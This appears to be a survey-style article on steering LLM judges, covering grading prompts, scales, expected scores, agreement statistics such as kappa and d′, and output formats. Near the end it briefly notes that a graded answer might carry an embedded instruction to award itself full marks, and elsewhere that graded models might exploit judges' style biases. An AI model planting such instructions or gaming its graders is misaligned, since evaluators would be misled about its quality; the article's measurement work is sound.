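# Methods for steering language models that grade other models' outputs: prompts, examples and fine-tuning compared

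## How a language model grades answers and how its grades are checked

A judge is a language model that grades, compares or classifies text, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, filter training data, supply rewards during training, and count how often a model does something unsafe. People can do this too, but scoring thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they work poorly for open-ended questions with many good answers. A judge's criteria are written in ordinary language, so a user can adapt it to a new task by changing the prompt.

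An off-the-shelf model may not grade the way its user wants. It may pass too many answers, favour long ones, or apply a different definition of "helpful" from the user's. Steering is any deliberate change to how a model grades, from rewriting one sentence of its instructions to retraining it. The methods differ greatly in cost and also in what they change about the grades, which is harder to see.

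Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions ranging from creative writing to mathematics, and had six models answer them. They then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, voted on the same material. On first-turn questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, these figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. The 85% also excludes every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, because Zheng and colleagues counted those as ties.

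### One judge call

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a judge call as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material to be graded, C is the context combined with it, P is the model's probability function, and E is the resulting evaluation.

The context usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the material to be graded. The MT-Bench prompt for comparing two answers instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and lists qualities to weigh, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It also instructs the model not to let the answers' order or length influence the verdict, to give a short explanation, and to put the final verdict in a fixed format so that a program can find it. The criteria are the part of the instructions that defines a good answer. A rubric is a set of criteria, often with a description for each score. Few-shot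 examples, which are graded cases for the judge to imitate, may follow the system prompt. The user's question and the answer or answers to grade come last.

The model splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words), converts each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. It then computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5, the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" at the position where the score belongs form the judge's distribution over verdicts.

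The program can turn that distribution into a single verdict by taking the most likely score, drawing one at random, or computing the average weighted by probability. The choice can change the result. Say a judge puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on 5 for one answer, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 2 for another. The most likely score is 4 for both, so the answers tie, but the averages of 4.4 and 3.2 separate them. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes this argument formally, and the measurements mostly support it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, using GPT-4o and three small open models. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also report that scoring from the distribution usually works better than taking the most likely score. Many commercial providers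 do not expose these probabilities, so their users can only call the judge several times and look at the spread of scores.

Asking the judge to reason before it scores narrows the distribution of scores it might give an answer. Wang and colleagues measured this with GPT-4o scoring single answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The standard deviation averaged 10.3% of the scale without reasoning and 3.9% with it. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which then determines the score. The narrower distribution doesn't show what score a different line of reasoning would have produced.

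Last, a parser (a small program) extracts the verdict from the text. Errors at this step can distort measured accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) let pairs of judges debate and saw accuracy rise by as much as 0.317. But their parser had recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and they had not logged how often that happened, so they did not attribute the gain to the debate.

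### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based grading

In pointwise grading the judge scores one answer alone, and in pairwise grading it picks the better of two or declares a tie. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats both as cases of one function J(C₁, …, Cₙ) with n candidates, and calls the grading listwise when n is larger than two. Pairwise grading can detect small differences that an absolute score misses, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 15 pairs for 6 models to 190 for 20. Pointwise grading needs fewer judgments, though its scores are likely to shift more when the user changes the judge model.

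Reference-based grading adds a reference solution to the prompt, and it works with either format. It helps most when the judge might otherwise repeat a mistake from the answer it is grading. In one test, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. It passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand without seeing the answers.

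### Where each steering method acts

Every method of steering intervenes at some point in this sequence.

| Point of action | Methods | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | Instructions and criteria, few-shot examples, prompt search | Access to the prompt; human labels for examples and search |
| The input vectors | Soft prompts: trained vectors placed before the text, with the model's weights fixed | Access to the model's internals, human labels, some computing power |
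| The weights | Fine-tuning by imitation, by preference pairs or by reinforcement learning | The same, usually with more labels and more computing power |
| The scores afterwards | Averaging repeated scores, moving the pass mark, correcting scores against human labels | The judge's outputs; labels for most corrections |

A system prompt is the usual starting point because it needs no training or labelled data, it works with models available only through an API, and colleagues can read and criticize it. The other methods generally include a prompt too, so a well-written prompt is the natural baseline. A fine-tuned judge that beats a careless two-line prompt may do so only because the prompt was poor.

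### Agreement, worked through on 100 verdicts

To check a judge, people compare its verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers. For example, people and a judge might each pass or fail 100 answers.

| | People: good | People: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 57 | 16 | 73 |
| Judge rejects | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of matching verdicts: (57 + 24) / 100 = 81%.

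Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides gave verdicts independently, each at its own overall rate. Here both would accept 0.73 × 0.60 = 43.8% of the time and both would reject 0.27 × 0.40 = 10.8% of the time, so pₑ = 0.546 and κ = (0.81 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Judging the Judges* (2024) describes the objection that kappa takes the judge's overall acceptance rate as given, although accepting too much is one of the faults a check should detect. Scott's pi instead pools the two rates before computing chance agreement. For this table it is 0.57, so the objection makes little difference here.

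Neither number shows whether the judge errs more by accepting bad answers or by rejecting good ones. The true acceptance rate, or sensitivity, is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, here 57 / 60 = 95%. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad answers that it accepts, here 16 / 40 = 40%. (Specificity, a common term in this literature, is one minus the false acceptance rate.) This judge is lenient, which its 81% accuracy does not show. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports the same pattern in a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of items overall. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

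The two rates also determine how far a reported score strays from the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the pass rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = true rate × true acceptance + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance

With the table's figures, the measured rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 73%, while the true rate is 60%. A better model with a true rate of 80% would get 84%, so the measured gap between the two models is 11 points instead of 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that win rates from pairwise grading have the same structure. Comparing models with an imperfect judge therefore tends to understate the difference between them, even if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

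Kappa also has a weakness when one verdict is rare, as it often is in safety testing. Suppose people flag 2 outputs in 100 as violations and the judge flags 2 different ones. They agree on 96%, chance agreement is 96.08%, and kappa is −0.02. If they had flagged one output in common, kappa would rise to 0.49. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which has judges look for boundary violations by coding agents, reports kappas near or below zero for several judges and attributes most of them to this effect. With so few positive cases, raw counts are more informative than any coefficient.

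A judge's kappa also depends on the test set. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges had raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. The study attributes this gap to chance agreement, which cannot fully explain it. With three roughly balanced verdicts, chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The two measures also seem to cover different sets of verdicts, since raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties and kappa appears to include them.

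For scores on a scale, a judge that gives 4 where a person gave 5 is less wrong than one that gives 1. Krippendorff's alpha can account for this by weighting each disagreement by how far apart the ratings are. It too corrects for chance, and it accepts more than two raters. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), which tested models that are now old, the best judges matched human ratings exactly 79% of the time. Alpha between people and models was 0.35–0.42 when every mismatch counted the same and 0.49–0.60 when near misses counted for less.

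### Consistency

Consistency is whether the judge gives the same verdict again, and measuring it requires no human labels. Test-retest reliability compares repeated runs on identical input. The position flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places; Yang and colleagues measured 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in their study. A third check is to reword the instructions and keep everything else the same. Zhu warns against using repeated runs in its place, since runs under one prompt show only the randomness of sampling and not the effect of different wording.

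A judge can pass the first check, repeatability, and still grade badly, since a judge that always answered "A" would be perfectly repeatable. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) and also the strongest bias towards one position.

Other label-free statistics need even more care. KR-20, a coefficient from psychological testing that measures how consistent a test's items are with one another, reflects the collection of answers far more than the judge. Zhu computed it on Claude Haiku's verdicts and got 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality.

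### Three things that steering can change

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) models a grade as the sum of the answer's quality, a persistent error that recurs whenever the judge grades that kind of answer, and a random error that varies from call to call. A steering method may reduce the random error, shift the scale or the pass mark, or improve discrimination, which is the ability to tell good answers from bad regardless of where the pass mark is set.

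Random variation is the easiest error to reduce. If the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 1 point, averaging four independent scores reduces it to 0.5, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.25. A persistent error of 0.8 points is still 0.8 after sixteen calls. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proves the corresponding result for whole evaluations, that more data shrinks every noise term but only adding different judges shrinks the term for judge bias. How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error is random, and often little of it is. When Yang and colleagues polled the same Qwen3 model repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, its errors on different votes had a correlation of at least 0.94. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.482.

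Threshold and discrimination are harder to separate because accuracy depends on both. For example, two hypothetical judges might each grade 50 good and 50 bad answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Bad answers accepted | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reported pass rate (true rate 50%) | 65% | 35% |
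| Sensitivity index d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Criterion c | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Judges A and B have the same accuracy and kappa, but A accepts four times as many bad answers as B. The last two rows come from signal-detection theory, in which each answer produces some amount of evidence and the judge accepts the answer when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is measured by d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the position of the threshold by c = −½ (z(H) + z(F)), where H is the true acceptance rate, F is the false acceptance rate and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A negative c means that the judge is lenient. By these measures, A and B discriminate equally well and differ only in their thresholds.

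Moving either pass mark to the middle would bring the reported rate to the correct 50%. Accuracy would rise only from 75% to about 78%. The remaining 22 errors in 100 come from good and bad answers that look alike to the judge, and no choice of threshold can separate those. The practical test for any steering method follows from this: look at both rates before and after. If true and false acceptance fall together, the judge has probably just become stricter. If false acceptance falls and true acceptance holds, it has become better at telling answers apart. (Random error blurs the evidence and so lowers d′ too, which is why averaging can bring a modest gain in discrimination.)

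Sensitivity and criterion can also vary separately in real models, at least in a related task. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a software tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but the first rarely called the tool and the second called it on most examples. Adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct labels raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Whether judges respond the same way would have to be tested separately.

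A judge that scores on a scale can also spread its scores out or bunch them together. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) measures discrimination in 16 video-grading models as the gap between the average scores for the worst and the best videos, and finds that it correlates with leniency. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, since a judge that uses more of the scale will show a wider gap even if it ranks the videos no better.

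Judge models make three persistent errors. Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their quality. Self-preference bias is a tendency to favour answers that the judge model itself wrote. These biases do more harm than leniency that raises every score by the same amount. Such leniency doesn't change the ranking, and a higher pass mark corrects it. Length bias, for example, ranks some bad answers above good ones, and neither a new pass mark nor repeating the same call corrects the order.

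## Written instructions, criteria and answer formats

A written instruction can specify the task, the criteria, the range of scores and what each score means, whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict, and the exact output format. If the instruction doesn't specify something, the judge model uses defaults learned in training, which vary from model to model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a typical general-purpose template, which asks for a rating "on a scale of 1-10 for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". Suppose a company wants to grade a chatbot that answers customers' questions from its help articles. An instruction in the same style might be:

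> Rate the chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and helpfulness.

Under this instruction, a friendly answer with an invented refund deadline could get a 3 because the deadline is wrong, or a 7 because the rest is useful. The instruction doesn't define accuracy as agreement with the article, and nothing in it separates a 6 from a 7. A more precise version could be:

> You will see a customer's question, a help article and a chatbot's answer. Grade only whether the article supports the answer. Ignore tone and length.
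>
> - 3: The article supports every factual statement in the answer.
> - 2: The article supports the main point but not every detail.
> - 1: The article contradicts the main point or does not cover it.
>
> If the chatbot replies that the article does not cover the question, give 3 when that is true and 1 when it is false.
>
> First list each factual statement in the answer and copy the sentence that supports it, or write "none". Then write the score on the last line in the form {"score": number}.

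This version grades one quality, ties each score to something the judge can check, and specifies how to handle an awkward case. The list of statements comes before the score because a model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after the score cannot change it. This version also defines quality more narrowly. If the company's reviewers care about tone, a judge using the precise instruction could agree with them less often than one using the vague instruction.

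### How much detail helps

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared short and long grading prompts on ten reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In two of the tasks, the models rated sentences written by Grok 4.1, about 500 for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. People also rated the sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, with ten raters for each sentence in the sentiment task and 15 for each in the toxicity task. Each task tested 120 judge designs, which combined three prompts, four scales and ten models.

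In the third task, the judges received a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, along with the correct answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had to decide whether Gemini's answer was correct. Three prompts, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models combined to make 60 designs, and each design graded the same 600 answers.

The base prompt states the task in a sentence or two. The short in-context prompt adds fuller instructions and three or four examples. The long in-context prompt adds detailed scoring rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples (14 in the third task).

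| | Base prompt | Short, with examples | Long, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: agreement with people (alpha) | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
| Toxicity: average error per sentence, in points | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Correctness: accuracy | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Correctness: errors in 12,000 verdicts | 406 | 386 | 475 |
| Correctness: leniency | 81.3% | 73.3% | 52.4% |
| False acceptances (errors × leniency) | 330 | 283 | 249 |
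| False rejections (the remaining errors) | 76 | 103 | 226 |

Leniency in this study means the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. Unlike the false acceptance rate, it can fall either because the judge accepts fewer bad answers or because it rejects more good ones. The last two rows of the table show that both happened. Compared with the base prompt, the long prompt avoided about 80 false acceptances but added about 150 false rejections, so it mainly made judges stricter.

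The long prompt's instructions suggest why. The judge must check the reasoning behind a matching answer and fail the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A judge that applies this stricter standard of correctness will reject some responses with the right final value. The long prompt therefore differs from the base prompt in length, examples and standard, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

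The small overall loss of accuracy is weak evidence against long prompts, because most of the labels came from the judges' own majority verdicts. When at least 90% of the 60 designs agreed on an answer, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth. They labelled only the other 47 answers by hand. On the 124 answers where agreement was high but not complete, errors rose from 47 with the base prompt to 159 with the long one, but an "error" there is a verdict that differed from the majority's. On the 47 answers labelled by hand, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.3%, though prompt detail had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for that group.

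The long prompt brought judges' toxicity scores closer to people's, but for sentiment, alpha stayed between 0.963 and 0.964 whatever the prompt. People agreed with each other less about toxicity (alpha 0.68, against 0.86 for sentiment), so there was more ambiguity for the instructions to resolve. Part of the toxicity gain came from correcting scores on one badly chosen scale, which ran from −3 to 3. As the prompt grew longer, the gap between the judges' average score and the human average shrank from 0.21 to 0.12 points with that scale included, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 without it. The error on individual sentences depended less on that scale, as prompt detail changed it by an average of 0.12 points with the scale included and 0.10 without it.

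Changing the model usually mattered more than rewriting the prompt. Leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the 47 hand-labelled answers, changing only the model reversed 36.5% of verdicts, compared with 17.5% when the prompt was changed. No model was best in every case. For toxicity, for example, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others. Averaging the scores of three designs, each using a different model, reduced the gap from the human average by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

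Models also responded differently to the same rewriting. Nine of the ten became stricter with the long prompt, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not, and Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed (97.4% to 96.8%). DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors with the base prompt and 76 with the long one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts as a default, which is reasonable when false alarms and misses are equally harmful. A team that screens for dangerous outputs may prefer the stricter judge, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss.

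### Choosing a scale

Changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points on the 1–7 range. The −3 to 3 scale caused the largest shifts, raising toxicity scores by 0.31 points on average. Toxicity has no opposite, so a judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 to mean that it isn't toxic, and converting to the 1–7 range turns that 0 into a 4. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average shift was 0.07.

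Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found smaller errors with finer scales. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the two coarser ones. Rounding could explain much of this difference. The human scores are averages of 10 or 15 ratings, so they usually fall between whole numbers, which a judge restricted to whole points cannot match. If errors on the finer scales follow a normal distribution, rounding to whole points would raise the average error from about 0.33 to 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.55 to 0.60 for toxicity. The observed errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61.

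Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached the opposite conclusion, that a 0–5 scale works best. They had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. Their measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

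The table gives the agreement between the models' and the students' average scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure of agreement drops when a judge ranks the items as people do but scores them all a point higher.

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
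| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Scoring rules are a more likely explanation for the conflict than different tasks, because both studies tested toxicity and Li and colleagues found 0–5 best there too. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a judge could answer 3.7 out of 5 and did not have to round on the coarse scale. Their human raters also used the same scale as the models each time, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared every scale with human ratings from 1 to 7.

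Some of the weakness of the 0–10 scale may come from the human raters. Agreement among the six men dropped from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at about 0.93. The 0–5 scale's overall lead over the 0–100 scale is only 0.013, which is weak evidence that it is better, given only 150 items.

A longer scale also doesn't guarantee that the judge makes finer distinctions. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, compared with 17% on a scale from 1 to 9. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which a GPT-4 judge's scores on a ten-point rubric separated only three levels of human-rated quality (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10).

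A single criterion is often graded on either two levels (met or not met) or three (adding partial credit). In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of criteria for research reports written by AI agents, dropping partial credit raised agreement between model judges and people from about 0.55 to 0.73 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each verdict class equally. Part of that gain comes from having fewer levels, since random guessing scores about one half with two levels and one third with three if all verdicts are equally common.

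Even a single judge's scores are not interchangeable across scales. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to the same range and compared them. The average intraclass correlation was 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, and as low as 0.48 for Mistral 7B, the smallest model. If a team changes the scale halfway through a project, scores may shift even when the quality of the outputs has not changed.

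### The expected score

The probability-weighted average of a judge's scores, known as the expected score, supplies finer distinctions even when the scale has few levels:

E = Σ s × p(s)

For example, a judge might assign these probabilities to two answers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answer B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

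The probabilities of the valid scores add up to 0.95, so the program divides each weighted sum by 0.95. Answer A gets (0.02 + 0.16 + 0.90 + 1.80 + 0.50) / 0.95 = 3.56, and answer B gets (0.00 + 0.04 + 0.39 + 2.00 + 1.50) / 0.95 = 4.14. The two answers would tie if the program used only the most likely score, which is 4 for both.

Most of the benefit comes from breaking such ties. On RewardBench, when GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, using the expected score instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the expected score was higher for the better answer 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues count a tie as half right, so breaking the ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ties were more common (35%) and accuracy rose more, from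 72.2% to 79.3%. Using the expected score therefore improves discrimination and requires no extra calls.

Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, so that an answer with some chance of a very low score ranks below an equally good one without that risk. This added only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama on RewardBench.

### Lists of criteria and checklists

Long criteria often mix several questions, which a list can separate. In Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), splitting the criteria into a list without changing their content slightly lowered agreement among five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Alpha fell from 0.577 to 0.556 on SummEval and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that physicians have graded.

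Han and Kim then tried to repair unclear items without using any human labels. The five judges gave a separate verdict on each item, and an editor model rewrote the items on which they disagreed most. On SummEval, agreement among the judges was 0.069 higher than with the original criteria. Editing the same number of other items, chosen at random, produced almost none of that increase. Agreement with the human experts did not improve; the rank correlation changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On HealthBench and on a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose by the minimum that Han and Kim had set in advance for counting a change as an effect.

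Disagreement among judges shows that a sentence has several readings, but not which one people intended. The editor model had to choose a reading, and the judges then converged on it. A team that tunes its criteria until several judges agree may therefore have improved only consistency, and it needs human labels to check whether the judges now apply the intended reading.

Checklists are more specific than general criteria because they contain yes-or-no questions written for one task, such as whether an answer gives the right height for Mount Everest. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, used GPT-4o to generate checklists in six ways and tested them on eight judges. They first graded each case ten times without a checklist, then applied one only where the verdicts had varied.

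This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type with pairwise grading on LLMBar, but in none of 48 with pointwise scoring on InFoBench, a set of answers to detailed instructions. No type of checklist was best for every judge.

The two test sets differ in the answers they contain and in how closely their human graders agreed, as well as in grading format. LLMBar's pairs include attractive answers that fail to follow the instruction, a kind of mistake that a checklist can expose. Its human annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. The experts' scores for the 250 InFoBench answers had correlations of only 0.35 on the easy part and 0.52 on the hard part, so even a real improvement would have been difficult to detect.

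The model can also grade each criterion in a separate call. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared ways of applying nine criteria to graduate students' English writing. The model tended to agree more with human assessors when it scored each criterion separately than when it scored all nine at once. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study of essay scoring and instruction following that found the same tendency, and also found that grading was worse with more complex rubrics. Separate calls multiply the cost by the number of criteria, and the user must still decide how to combine the scores.

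### One answer at a time or two

The choice between pointwise and pairwise grading affects how easily style can sway the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had a separate model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases under pairwise grading and 9% under pointwise grading. The judges were four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and their size made little difference.

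In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction, and the prompt told the judge to assess only whether they did. Pointwise judges gave equal scores to 85–93% of these pairs. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt explicitly offered that option.

A judge that gives most answers the same score will rarely change its preferences, so a low rate of changed preferences does not prove better grading. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is better, the best format depended on the model. With its best settings for each format, GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy when it compared two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% against 74.2% for comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a stronger model can make use of the second answer.

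These results favour pointwise grading when many answers may be equally good or when the model being graded might exploit the judge's bias toward certain styles. Pairwise grading suits a capable judge when one answer is better than the other.

### Reasoning before the score

Many prompts ask the judge to explain itself before it gives a score. This often made scoring less accurate for models without special training in reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used expected scores, grading without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Leaving out the explanation raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when it scored single answers on RewardBench. When they used only the most likely score, accuracy rose less, from 69.6% to 72.2%. This difference fits their finding that an explanation narrows the distribution of scores, since the expected score depends on that spread.

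Some small models did worse at directly comparing answers when they had to name the better one without explaining first. Prometheus 2 7B, an open model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench under this condition.

For recent reasoning models, the amount of reasoning seems to matter little on the tasks tested so far. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured 96.5% accuracy with default effort and 96.4% with low effort, and leniency of 69.2% and 66.9% respectively. Their judges saw the correct answer, though, so most verdicts needed only a comparison. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' calls to software tools, includes cases without a reference answer. In the published comparisons, switching thinking on or off for one judge, QwQ-32B, changed its agreement with the correct verdicts by at most 0.2 points, with or without a reference answer. The difference is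 so small that the switch may not have stopped the model from reasoning.

Asking the grader for an explanation before its verdict does not guarantee a better verdict. HealthBench's official grading prompt does this, and Han and Kim found that it scored 0.062 lower on macro F1 than their plain version of the criteria. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking for the explanation first.

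### The form of the output

Many prompts specify JSON, a standard format with named fields, so that the verdict is easy to extract. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON in their replies, but only a few consistently returned JSON alone. A parser that searches the reply for the JSON will therefore miss fewer verdicts than one that accepts only pure JSON.

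When a judge gives its verdicts in plain text, a parser can fail to read many of them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measures how much a judge's verdicts vary between runs. Its parser could not read about 24% of one judge's verdicts, though it could read almost all of the other's. The cause was a fault in how the first judge generated its text.

Constrained decoding is the stricter method. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and the model chooses among the rest. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect on accuracy in general tasks but did not test judges. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B.

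A strict format can leave no room for reasoning. If the model may output only a score field, it has to choose a number immediately. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) shows an extreme case in mathematics. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of a set of hard problems when it reasoned in ordinary text, 51% when it had to write valid JSON with any structure, and 10% when it could reply only by filling in the arguments of a function call.

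Letting the model reason freely before it writes the JSON avoids this problem. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), six Qwen models did at least as well with JSON answers as with plain-text ones when both followed the same free reasoning. On a letter puzzle, Qwen3.5-4B scored 84.1% with plain text, 87.7% with JSON, and 88.8% when the program also enforced the JSON format and valid answers.

Evidence from judges themselves is mixed. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a prompt that asked for a JSON object with a separate verdict on each measure beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and outputs from different models, the JSON prompt was 3.9 points better on easy cases and 2.4 points better on medium ones, but 0.8 points worse on hard ones. The JSON prompt also made the judge consider each measure separately, so the gain may come more from splitting the criteria than from the syntax.

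Users should also check that format enforcement works. Han and Kim found that one provider's service for bulk requests did not apply the format they had specified, so one of their planned judges failed its preliminary checks.

### System prompt or user message

A developer can put grading instructions in the system prompt or in the user message with the material to grade. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) says that, by convention, instructions in the system prompt apply throughout the conversation and override conflicting ones elsewhere. This is a reason to put the criteria there, because the answer being graded might contain an instruction to give it full marks.

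Papers differ in how much they put in the system prompt. Li and colleagues use it for a single line telling the model that it is an expert, and put everything else in the user message. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) puts the full instructions in the system prompt and repeats the output format after the two answers.

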